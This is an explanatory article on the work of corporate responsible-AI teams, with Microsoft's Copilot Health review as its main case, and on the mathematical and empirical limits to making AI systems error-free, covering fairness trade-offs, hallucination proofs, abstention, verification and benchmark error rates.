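# Ethics and responsible-AI teams at large technology companies, and whether any AI system can be made free of errors

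## What responsible-AI teams do and what counts as an error

Responsible AI is the work of finding, reducing and governing the harms and mistakes of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It includes work on fairness, privacy, safety and transparency. A responsible-AI team is any group in a company whose main job is this work, whether the company calls it ethics, responsibility, trust and safety, preparedness or something else.

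People in these teams come from several professions. Emanuel Moss and Jacob Metcalf, two researchers who interviewed them at a large number of Silicon Valley companies, call them "ethics owners". According to Stanford HAI's *Inescapable Logics and Unresolvable Tensions* (2020), their titles ranged from responsible AI lead to civil liberties lead, and some were engineers while others came from law, social science or the humanities. Much of the work also happens outside any central team, where embedded practitioners do it as members of a product or model team. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of industry practitioners. In the earlier studies, individual advocates mostly improvised the work, whereas studies from 2023 onwards describe dedicated posts for engineers, designers, ethics specialists and policy analysts.

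### One chatbot feature, from policy to monitoring

Copilot Health is a feature of Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. Users give it health questions, medical records and data from wearable devices, and it responds with personalized guidance. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* describes how the company built and released the feature, and the account covers most of the tasks that a responsible-AI team may have.

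Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard is an internal rulebook for the company's AI systems. Some systems must also go through a closer Sensitive Use review. A system needs this review if it could have a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. Copilot Health went through the review because health information is sensitive.

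The product team and the Office of Responsible AI, Microsoft's central team, then worked out what could go wrong. They were most concerned that the chatbot would answer from a poor source, such as an unknown personal blog, or answer without facts it needed. For example, a user who asks about a sore calf may not mention a recent long-haul flight, even though the safe answer depends on it.

Clinicians and safety specialists helped design large automated trials of the chatbot's answers. More than 250 licensed clinicians from over two dozen countries, along with members of the public, judged its clarity, tone, helpfulness and safety. The team also did some red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail so that the developer can act on the failures they find.

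Advising engineers means turning such worries into design features. Copilot Health, for example, uses a framework from the US National Academy of Medicine to identify credible sources. It shows answer cards written by Harvard Health for more than 500 common conditions and treatments, and it asks follow-up questions, such as how long a symptom has lasted.

A model or product must then pass a launch review inside the company before release. Microsoft counted nearly 2,500 reviews of generative-AI products and features in the year to June 2026, and more than 450 Sensitive Use reviews. It released Copilot Health in May 2026 only to selected adults in the United States, so that the team could gather feedback first.

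After a release, Microsoft logs how its systems behave and investigates outside reports. Its security response centre received over 11,000 submissions in 2025, and more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases. Microsoft also studies testing methods, and one Microsoft Research group found that common ways of scoring red-teaming exercises, and of using one AI system to grade another, can lead to unreliable conclusions about safety.

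Google's *Progress Report* (2026) lists nearly the same tasks as Microsoft does, from research and policy through testing, mitigation and launch review to monitoring. Both companies are describing their own work. Microsoft does not report how many wrong answers the clinicians found in Copilot Health, or how many remained at launch, so the case is good evidence of what the tasks are but not of how well anyone performed them. It suggests that the product team did much of the work itself, with the central office advising and reviewing.

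### Where the teams came from

Large companies mostly set up responsible-AI teams between 2016 and 2019. Deng and colleagues limited their search to studies from 2018 onward because most technology companies began actively engaging with responsible AI that year.

Microsoft took up AI ethics early. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, spoke about the subject at a developer conference in 2016, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Does an AI Ethicist Do?*. Eric Horvitz, the head of its research division, and Brad Smith, its president, then founded an advisory committee called Aether. According to Horvitz's website, the committee was founded in 2016 and its first year of work was 2017, when a working group drew up criteria for sensitive uses. Nine years later, Microsoft sent Copilot Health for review under nearly the same criteria. The Office of Responsible AI had taken over reviews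 of sensitive uses after 2019. ITPro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?* presented the office's rules as a safeguard against another Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had taught to post abuse.

At Google, the pressure came partly from staff. Thousands of employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a deal to supply the Pentagon with AI expertise for analysing drone footage. Google gave up the deal and wrote its AI Principles, as ITPro reported in *Google launches advisory board to help it develop ethical AI*. By December 2018, Google had a responsible innovation team to make first assessments, backed by a group of senior experts, and a council of executives for the hardest cases. Together they had completed more than 100 reviews and held back a general-purpose facial-recognition service.

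Facebook formed its responsible-AI team after the Cambridge Analytica scandal of March 2018, when the public learned that a political consultancy had taken the personal data of tens of millions of users. According to *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (Hao, 2021), the chief technology officer then asked Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had built much of the company's AI, to start a group to examine how its algorithms affected society.

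In *Ethics Owners*, Moss and Metcalf describe the job as "translating public pressure into new corporate practices", which fits Google and Facebook especially well. This description also explains why such teams are persistently suspected of ethics washing, the use of ethics work to improve a company's image without changing its conduct. A company that founds a team in the middle of a scandal is likely to be accused of it. Decoupling, a milder notion, is a gap between the policies an organisation announces and what its staff do day to day, which can arise without anyone intending to deceive.

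The work has since divided into specialties. Fairness and ethics specialists look at how products treat different groups of people. Google, for example, has had a product fairness team, ProFair, that tests products from the user's perspective. Trust and safety staff deal with harmful content and misuse. A newer branch evaluates frontier risk, which is the risk that the most capable models could help cause severe harm such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Google and Microsoft each have a separate framework for it. The head of trust and safety at Google and the head of responsibility at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, signed the announcement of Google's latest report, *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026).

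Research is similarly divided. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to sort 3,555 papers from AI ethics and AI safety by how far each engaged with the other field. They classed 95.4% as disengaged and only 32 papers as openly confrontational. The high rate of disengagement probably reflects separation more than hostility, since a paper on a narrow technical problem has little reason to discuss a neighbouring field.

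### What counts as an error

An error is an output that departs from a system's specification, which states what the system should do. Without a specification, people can call an output unwelcome but not wrong. *Omission and commission errors underlying AI failures* (Chanda and Banerjee, 2022) similarly says that an AI system fails when its decision goes against its designers' objectives. Engineers sometimes distinguish errors from failures. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) follows a standard in which an error is a mistaken state or human action, and a failure is the system's inability to perform as required.

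The simplest kind of error is a wrong answer. Chanda and Banerjee reproduce an exchange in which a user asked the language model GPT-3 how many eyes his foot had, and it answered two. A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. A model can instead abstain, which means declining to answer, for example by saying that it does not know. But a chatbot that abstained on every question would be useless, even though it would never be wrong.

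A detection system can produce a false positive, flagging something it should have left alone, or a false negative, missing something it should have flagged. Chanda and Banerjee describe a false positive in eastern China, where a traffic camera reported a driver for holding a phone when he was scratching his face. Developers can often reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. While testing MAI-Image-1, an image generator, Microsoft's staff found that it might draw children where a request only implied them, as in "people jumping on a trampoline". They made the filter more sensitive and accepted that it would block some harmless pictures.

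The result of such a trade-off depends on the base rate, the share of cases that truly have the property in question. Suppose that 10 messages in 10,000 break a rule, and that a filter catches nine of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It will flag about 100 acceptable messages along with the nine that break the rule, so more than 90% of its flags will be wrong even though the filter sounds accurate.

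Errors can also be unfair to particular groups. Amazon built a tool to pick out promising applicants for software jobs, but dropped it after it consistently rated women's CVs below men's. Chanda and Banerjee think the tool probably learned from a workforce in which most engineers, and therefore most high performers, were men. It favoured verbs such as "executed", which men used more often. Each rejection might have looked reasonable on its own because the fault was in the pattern across applicants. Finding such a pattern takes what Deng and colleagues call fairness testing, which checks whether a system produces systematically different outcomes for different social groups.

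Harm is separate from correctness. A wrong date for a minor battle is an error that hurts almost nobody. Accurate instructions for making a weapon answer the user's question correctly, and they count as an error only because the developer's specification forbids them.

An output can also match the specification and still do harm because the specification was wrong. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) calls this kind of designer's mistake *misspecification*, a gap between what the designer intended and what they implemented. Khlaaf gives the example of an automated car that must move into the correct lane before a turn. The car could meet that requirement and still cause a collision, so it also needs a rule against crossing a lane boundary if doing so would force other road users to brake or swerve sharply.

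Facebook's ranking models are the best-known case. Hao reports that engineers tested each new model on a small share of users and discarded it if it reduced engagement (likes, comments, shares) too much. Models that passed also tended to favour outrage and misinformation. According to an internal presentation from 2016, 64% of all joins to extremist groups were due to the company's own recommendation tools. Those recommendations were successes when judged by the engagement target. Moss says more generally that many of the most intractable social effects of technology come from products that "work exactly as intended".

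No specification is complete, so defects of this kind are easy to find. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a stricter test. Let $G_H(\pi)$ be the expected score of a way of behaving, $\pi$, under the objective people stated, and $G_S(\pi)$ its expected score under the criterion the developer specified. The specification has a consequential defect if optimising $G_S$ can select behaviour that violates what people required. A difference between the two scores is not enough, because a criterion that doubled every score would differ almost everywhere and still rank the same behaviour first. Facebook's engagement target seems to have had a consequential defect. Counting errors against the target would not have exposed it, because the target defined what counted as an error.

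### The claim about unavoidable errors

People who discuss responsible-AI teams often argue for their purpose from the premise that no tractable method removes every error from an AI system, where tractable means achievable with the time, money and computation actually available. Some errors, called residual error, therefore remain after the developer has applied all its chosen mitigations. Laws and standards call the remaining chance and severity of harm residual risk. If errors remain, someone chooses which to reduce and which to accept, and the argument concludes that responsible-AI teams exist to do this. The premises need testing against mathematical proofs, though Chanda and Banerjee informally support the first by calling it unrealistic to expect developers of driverless vehicles to think up most of the unusual situations on the road. The argument can at most establish that a choice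 takes place, because a company with no responsible-AI team also makes one, if only by releasing a product as it stands. It doesn't settle the organisational questions of whether a separate team makes the choice and whether the company listens.

Each part of the question needs different evidence. A proof can settle whether an error-free method is possible, but only under the proof's assumptions. Tests and incident records can show how often a particular system errs on the cases that someone tried or reported. For the organisational questions, company documents are the best source on official rules and structures, but a company's account of its own policy cannot rule out decoupling of policy from practice. Interviews get closer to daily practice, though their samples are small and they rely on what people are willing to tell. Surveys can indicate how common an experience is among respondents.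 The most direct way to learn whether a tool or procedure changes anything is a trial that compares practitioners who use it with others who do not. Case histories can trace a single decision or closure in detail, but they don't show how typical it was. Publication records show what company researchers study, but not whether product teams use that research.

Researchers know much more about what Western practitioners report than about what would change their conduct. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews, with 27 participants on average, 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops. Only two ran controlled experiments. About four in five studies included participants from the United States, and nine included anyone from Asia. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, so they know the field unusually well but are also part of it.

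## What mathematical proofs say about removing every error

The argument for responsible-AI teams based on unavoidable error rests on three premises. The first is that some errors remain in an AI system whatever its developer does. The second is that reducing one kind of error increases another. The third is that no practical search finds every way a system can fail, so developers cannot eliminate failures by fixing them one by one.

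The first premise is false if it covers every AI system. Noughts and crosses has fewer than 6,000 possible positions, so a program can store a best move for each and never make a mistake. The conclusion that someone has to choose between errors requires only the weaker premise that the systems companies actually release will contain errors nobody can practically remove. Mathematical proofs cannot establish this for a particular product, but they can identify the conditions that force errors and what must be given up to escape those conditions.

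### Trading one kind of error for another

In this example, which uses invented but realistic figures, a filter removes rule-breaking posts from a social network. Of 1,000,000 posts, 5,000 (0.5%) break the rules and 995,000 are acceptable. The filter scores each post and removes those that score above a threshold chosen by its developers. At a low threshold, it catches 95% of violating posts and wrongly removes 1% of acceptable ones. At a high threshold, it catches 80% of violating posts and wrongly removes 0.1% of acceptable ones.

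| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Violating posts removed | 4,750 | 4,000 |
| Violating posts missed | 250 | 1,000 |
| Acceptable posts wrongly removed | 9,950 | 995 |
| Share of removals that are correct | 32% | 80% |

Moving to the high threshold lets 750 more violating posts through and spares 8,955 acceptable ones, or about 12 for each additional violation missed. The move is therefore worthwhile only if a missed violation does less than 12 times as much harm as a wrongful removal. How the two harms compare can't be calculated, and it depends on the kind of violation. Few people would delete 12 acceptable posts to stop one advertisement for fake sunglasses, but many would do so to stop one threat of violence.

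A developer who minimises the total number of errors would choose the high threshold, which produces 1,995 errors rather than 10,200. That choice still involves an implicit judgement, because it treats a missed threat as exactly as bad as a deleted holiday photo.

The trade-off is certain as long as the developers only move the threshold. Lowering it can add removals but never take any away, so misses cannot rise and wrongful removals cannot fall. A better filter can reduce both errors. One that caught 97% of violations and wrongly removed 0.05% of acceptable posts would miss 150 violations and wrongly remove about 500 posts, which is better than both columns of the table. The premise that reducing one error raises the other therefore holds for changing the settings of one filter but is not a general law.

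Better filters still cannot remove every error, because the same sentence may be a threat from a stranger and a joke from a friend, and a filter given only the sentence must treat both alike. Let $\eta(x)$ be the share of posts with observable features $x$ that break the rules. Any fixed rule for removing or keeping those posts misclassifies at least a share $\min(\eta(x), 1-\eta(x))$ of them. Statisticians call the average of this quantity over all posts the Bayes error. No algorithm using the same features can have a lower error rate, though one that also used information about who was writing to whom might.

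Companies can also reduce the trade-off by paying for human review. The filter could automatically remove posts above the high threshold and send those between the two thresholds to moderators. The moderators would receive 9,705 posts per million, of which 750 break the rules. If they judged every one correctly, the system would miss only 250 violations and wrongly remove only 995 posts, the better figure from each column. But on a network with a billion posts a day, this would take 9.7 million human reviews daily.

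### Fairness when base rates differ

Mathematics sets tighter limits on how much improving a system can help with fairness between groups. This became clear in a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as high risk much more often than white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups, which could be true even if ProPublica was right.

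In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved that a score can meet three requirements that each sound fair only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The first requirement is that the score be calibrated within each group, so that about 30% of the people in each group who score 0.3 have the property being predicted. The second is that people who have the property receive the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who do not have it also receive the same average score in both groups.

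The proof takes a few lines. In a group with base rate $p$, let $y$ be the average score of people who have the property and $x$ the average score of those who do not. Calibration makes the average score of the whole group equal to $p$, so

$$p\,y + (1-p)\,x = p, \quad \text{or} \quad (1-p)\,x = p\,(1-y).$$

The other two requirements make $x$ and $y$ the same in both groups. If the groups have different values of $p$, both equations can hold only when $x = 0$ and $y = 1$, so everyone with the property scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. Kleinberg and his co-authors also showed that a score can nearly meet all three requirements only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

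Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, obtained a similar result for tools that sort people into high and low risk. It uses four quantities for each group:

- $p$ is the base rate.
- $FPR$, the false-positive rate, is the share of people without the property whom the tool flags.
- $FNR$, the false-negative rate, is the share of people with the property whom the tool misses.
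- $PPV$, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who really have the property.

In a group of $N$ people, the tool correctly flags $(1-FNR)\,pN$ and wrongly flags $FPR\,(1-p)N$. By the definition of $PPV$, the ratio of wrong flags to correct ones is $(1-PPV)/PPV$. Hence

$$\frac{FPR\,(1-p)}{(1-FNR)\,p} = \frac{1-PPV}{PPV},$$

and rearranging gives

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \times (1-FNR).$$

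Suppose that flags are right 80% of the time in both groups and that the tool misses 20% of true cases in both. The last two factors then multiply to 0.2, so the false-positive rate is 20% in a group with a base rate of 0.5 and 5% in a group with a base rate of 0.2. If each group has 1,000 people, the tool wrongly flags 100 of the 500 people without the property in the first group and 40 of the 800 in the second. A person without the property is four times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second.

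Developers could instead try to equalise the false-positive rates. If they managed to cut the higher rate to 5% while still catching the same 400 true cases, they would wrongly flag only 25 people in that group. Flags would then be right 94% of the time in that group and 80% of the time in the other, so anyone acting on a flag would have reason to treat it differently depending on the person's group.

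These theorems assume imperfect prediction and unequal base rates, and show that at least one kind of equality must then be given up. They don't prove that prediction must be imperfect, or settle which kind of equality to give up. A judge deciding whom to detain might care most about wrongful flags, while a clinic offering a harmless scan might care most about missed cases. The base rate can also be wrong. If a court measures reoffending by arrests, and the police watch one neighbourhood more closely, a score calibrated to those arrests will reproduce the difference in policing.

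### Why language models hallucinate

The best-known proofs about hallucination rest on quite different assumptions, and much of the disagreement over whether hallucination is inevitable comes from treating these proofs as if they were the same.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, studied models that have gone through only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. They assumed that this text contains no false statements, an assumption that favors the models. Their theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts, such as who ate a tuna sandwich at which restaurant last Tuesday. It also requires the model to be roughly calibrated, like a weather forecaster when it rains on about 30% of the days she gives a 30% chance of rain.

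Some true facts will be missing from the training text. A classic statistical method, the Good–Turing estimate, puts their combined probability at about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If many of the facts seen so far have turned up only once, there are probably many more that have not turned up yet. A calibrated model must give unseen statements about as much probability as the missing facts deserve. But it can't tell the true ones from the false ones, and the false ones are far more numerous, so almost all of that probability goes to falsehoods. With at least 99% probability over the choice of training text, and provided that unseen statements are on average equally likely to be true,

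$$\text{hallucination rate} \geq \widehat{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Here $\widehat{MF}$ is the share of facts that appear once and $n$ is the number of training documents. The last two terms are usually tiny. If half of all posts about people's lunches appeared only once, a calibrated model would invent about half of its statements on the subject.

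The proof gives no such floor for facts that the training text repeats or that follow from rules, such as sums. Most published articles are mentioned in several places, so the theorem does not explain why models have invented article titles. Kalai and Vempala suggest other possible causes for those errors, such as limited model capacity, which a different design might fix.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended this work to errors of every kind. Their idea was to compare writing a valid answer with the apparently easier job of recognising one. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements from the training text and half are random errors. The test uses the language model as a judge, counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold. They proved that

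$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta.$$

The term $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model generates an error, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is its error rate on the "Is it valid?" test. $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of plausible outputs that are valid, and $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of plausible outputs that are erroneous. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration as the gap between the probability the model gives to the outputs above the threshold and their probability in the training text.

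For example, a question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". In the version of the theorem that covers questions, the middle term of the inequality is therefore 2/364, or about 0.5%. A well-calibrated model that misjudges 10% of the test items must give wrong birthdays at least 19.5% of the time.

$\delta$ should be small after pretraining. If it were large, the model could fit its training text better by scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down, and training tends to make such easy improvements. Kalai and colleagues also derived a new form of the earlier result. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. They describe an efficient, calibrated algorithm that errs hardly more often than this, so the lower bound could not be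 much higher.

Models make many more errors than any such proof shows to be unavoidable. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, spelled out the word and correctly counted one, so the earlier miscounts were not evidence of an inherent limit.

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) went much further in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, showing that no computable model can learn every computable "ground truth", a function that gives the correct output for every input. They defined hallucination as any mismatch between the model and the ground truth. For any list of models that a computer can generate, one can number the possible prompts and define a ground truth whose answer to prompt 1 differs from model 1's, whose answer to prompt 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. A computer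 can calculate this function, and every model on the list gets at least one prompt wrong.

The proof constructs the function specifically so that those models will fail on it. This gives no reason to think any user would ask about that function, and a single wrong answer among infinitely many counts as failure. Xu and colleagues conclude that real models must hallucinate if people use them as general problem solvers. This holds if "general" means solving every problem a computer could solve, but it has little bearing on a system that only has to answer questions about a company's refund policy.

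Suzuki and colleagues (2025) replied directly in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They accept that a model will hallucinate on some of infinitely many possible inputs, but show that enough good training data and a suitable algorithm can make the probability of meeting such an input as small as one likes. The intuition is that very long inputs are rare, so one can choose a length that inputs exceed with arbitrarily low probability. Only finitely many inputs fall within that length, and a model could in principle learn the right answer to all of them.

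This is a good answer to Xu and colleagues, but a finite number can still be too many for training data to cover. There are about $2 \times 10^{28}$ strings of 20 letters. A model must therefore generalise from the examples it has, which it cannot do for arbitrary facts. More data would help if the set of facts were fixed. But Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data a constant fraction of items appears only once, however large the collection grows, and they suggest the minutes of public meetings as a source of such facts. Whether hallucinations become negligible in practice therefore depends on what people ask, which no theorem can determine.

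### Declining to answer

A model can avoid all these lower bounds on error by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that never hallucinates because it answers only from a database of questions and answers or with a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know." This system is consistent with their inequality because it is a badly calibrated model of ordinary text, which makes $\delta$ large. They therefore consider hallucination inevitable only for base models, which have had pretraining but no post-training. Post-training can reduce hallucinations while making calibration somewhat worse.

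Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations survive post-training because of the way developers grade models. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine graded answers simply as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave partial credit. Under right-or-wrong grading, a guess with a 10% chance of being correct scores 0.1 points on average and an abstention scores zero, so always guessing maximizes a model's expected score. Giving the model a search engine reduces the number of questions it cannot answer, but right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing on the rest.

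They propose that tests state a confidence target, $t$, in the question itself. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. A model with probability $q$ of being right then expects to score

$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $q$ is greater than $t$. At $t = 0.5$ a wrong answer costs one point, and at $t = 0.9$ it costs nine. Choosing $t$ is the same kind of decision as choosing the filter's threshold. A target of 0.9 might suit questions about drug doses and be tiresome in a pub quiz. Kalai and colleagues would ideally match the penalty to the harm that an error does, but think this impractical because the harm varies with the task and the user.

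Abstention also has a mathematical limit. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, starts from the classical result that no program can correctly answer every yes-or-no question in certain areas of mathematics. One example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop. A system that is allowed to abstain can avoid wrong answers, so Imamura asks how many questions it can still be guaranteed to answer.

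His main example concerns a set of axioms rich enough for ordinary arithmetic. Some statements follow from the axioms, some contradict them, and some do neither. No program that always responds can answer "yes" to every statement that follows and "no" to every statement that contradicts the axioms, even if any response is allowed for the rest. To avoid errors, such a program must therefore abstain on some statements that the axioms settle. In simpler areas, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, an algorithm can answer every question correctly.

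Imamura does not claim to prove a new theorem of computability, and his result concerns the worst case. It matters for an AI mathematician that is supposed to answer everything. The halting problem does not explain why a chatbot gives the wrong opening hours for a museum, so its developer should look for a more ordinary cause.

### Searching for every failure

Developers cannot find all of a chatbot's errors before release by testing every possible input, because there are too many. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are $10^{80}$ different sequences of 20 words, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe.

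Testing a random sample is practical, and its limits are easy to calculate. A system with failure rate $q$ passes $n$ independent tests with probability $(1-q)^n$, which falls to 5% when $q$ is about $3/n$. A system that passes a million tests therefore probably fails on fewer than three requests in a million. On a service that answers a billion requests a day, this still allows up to 3,000 failures daily. The calculation also assumes that users' requests resemble the tests, but an attacker looking for a weakness will deliberately send requests that differ from them.

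Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, rules out replacing tests with a program that inspects a system's code perfectly. If an inspector could always tell whether a program would ever print someone's home address, it could also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. For any program $P$, a developer could write a new program that runs $P$ silently and prints a home address if $P$ finishes. The new program would print the address exactly when $P$ finishes, so the inspector could tell whether $P$ finishes by inspecting the new program. Rice showed that the same holds for every property of what programs compute, except trivial ones that all programs have or none do.

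The theorem applies to an inspector that handles every program, always gives a verdict and is never wrong. An inspector that may reply "cannot tell" escapes it, much as an abstaining chatbot escapes the hallucination theorems. People can also prove things about one particular program. Moreover, a neural network of fixed size does a fixed amount of arithmetic on each input and then stops, so over a finite set of inputs its behaviour is decidable in principle. (An AI agent that writes and runs its own programs without limit is another matter.)

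For neural networks, the more relevant obstacle is computing time. Many networks use units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. If each unit stays in one of these two modes, the network is a linear formula that a computer can check quickly. But a network with 300 units has up to $2^{300}$ combinations of modes, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no algorithm can check all of them quickly unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

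NP-completeness describes the hardest cases, and a particular network may be much easier to verify. The same researchers verified several properties of experimental aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units each, by ruling out large numbers of combinations at once. Large language models are harder to verify, both because they are vastly bigger and because "never say anything false" does not translate into inequalities between numbers the way "never advise a turn towards the other aircraft" does.

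### Proofs that exclude a class of errors

Formal verification can do better than testing when a developer can write down precisely what a program must do. It is a mathematical proof that the program meets that specification for every input in a given range, and a separate program checks each step of the proof. Until recently, it was too expensive for most software. For example, seL4, the small core of an operating system, has about 8,700 lines of code and took roughly two person-years to build and 20 to verify.

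AI has reduced the effort needed to write proofs about software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes security proofs that its model Claude wrote for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

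The project used fuzz tests, which many open-source projects already maintain, instead of asking people to write specifications. A fuzz test is a small program that feeds random data to a library to see whether it crashes. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) explains how the project turned 239 of these tests into theorems. Software first combined each test and its library into a single program, with added checks that turn hidden memory errors into crashes. It then generated the statement that this program never crashes, and Claude tried to prove it. When Claude found a real bug, it repaired the library and proved the statement for the repaired version. Claude found hundreds of bugs, including some that appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which random testing would be unlikely to reach.

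Claude can make mistakes, but a mistaken proof does no harm here because the checker, Rocq, rejects it. This is one of the few settings where an unreliable AI system can produce output that is reliable in a precise sense. The method also resembles abstention, since it gives no guarantee for targets that Claude could not prove. According to EconoTimes, the companies planned to publish the specifications of those targets.

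The guarantee is narrow even where a proof succeeded. It covers only inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, in a single-threaded program running on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) points out that it does not cover problems from multithreading, libraries that load while a program is running, or misbehaving hardware. Some of these limits are likely to loosen. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports that, within days, the security company Zellic published a machine-checked proof about a complete program for x86 processors, which are more common than RISC-V and harder to model.

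Lim and colleagues raise the more serious problem that a proof about a fuzz test can be correct while the library still has a bug. Their example is a small library for reading data in pieces. Its fuzz test opens a stream, reads from it once and closes it, and one can prove that this never crashes. But the library compares each request with the total length of the stream instead of the length that remains, so a program that reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream will run 16 bytes past the end. The theorem does not cover reading twice, even though that is normal use.

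The gap is large in practice. Lim and colleagues examined 29 libraries with published proofs and found that the fuzz tests called only 22.1% of the available functions on average. They wrote broader test programs that cover 89.3% and allow any legitimate order of calls. Nobody has yet proved that the libraries pass these tests, and such proofs will be harder because they must cover call sequences of any length. Running the new programs as ordinary tests has already exposed more bugs.

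A specification can also go wrong in ways that are hard to see. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe a researcher who asked an AI tool to express in formal language the deliberately false claim that if $3^x = 5$, then $3^{x+2} = 51$ (the right answer is 45). The tool declared $x$ to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies $3^x = 5$, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. Tolmach and Klaus also cite tests in which leading models wrote formal descriptions of real software. Almost all the descriptions were grammatically correct, but they matched the code only about 46% of the time.

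Developers can therefore use formal verification to remove every error of a given kind, if they can define that kind exactly and accept the assumptions about the machine. But they must still decide what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification services, give the example of a queue that several programs use at once. Before anyone can verify it, someone must decide whether it should only avoid memory errors or also serve requests in order of arrival, and whether to assume that the computer may run out of memory. Software engineers can usually agree on these decisions. For a chatbot that answers questions about a sore calf, the corresponding decisions include how much risk of a missed blood clot to accept in return for fewer needless trips to hospital.

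## What tests and records of deployed systems show about error rates

Nobody has a proof of correctness for a general-purpose chatbot, so researchers have to measure how often it errs. The rate they find depends heavily on what they ask and what they count as wrong. On some recent tests the best models answer almost everything correctly, while on others they fail about half the time.

### How often current systems err

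*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's FACTS suite, which measures factual accuracy in four settings. In December 2025 the best model overall, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, averaged 68.8% across them. The newsletter *AI Benchmark Digest* (Aggregate Digest, 2026) listed the leading scores on each test in March 2026.

| Test | Task | Best score, December 2025 | Best score, March 2026 |
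|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Answer hard questions using a web search tool | 83.8% | 85.6% |
| Parametric | Answer trivia questions from memory | 76.4% | 78.9% |
| Grounding | Write a long answer that keeps to a supplied document | 74.2% | 76.2% |
| Multimodal | Answer questions about images | 46.9% | 46.9% |

Google has released Gemini 4 since then, so the best scores are probably higher now. The questions are also harder than those most people ask. For the memory test, Cheng and colleagues chose the least popular topics that still interested many users, and kept only questions that were difficult for several open-source models. One question was who played harmonica on the theme of *The Rockford Files*. An error rate of 21% on such questions doesn't show how often a model gets easier ones wrong, such as naming a capital city.

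The image test counts an answer as accurate only if it covers the essential facts and contradicts nothing in the picture or in common knowledge. Gemini 3 Pro covered the essential facts in 68% of its answers and avoided contradictions in 57%, but it did both in only 46%. The AI judge that marked the answers also made many mistakes. Human annotators agreed with 63% of the contradictions it reported, and it missed 22% of the contradictions they found.

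In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants, and each model answered every prompt six times. From these runs, the researchers estimated how often a model would answer all four variants in a family correctly on four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try but averaged only 86% on the stricter measure. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%.

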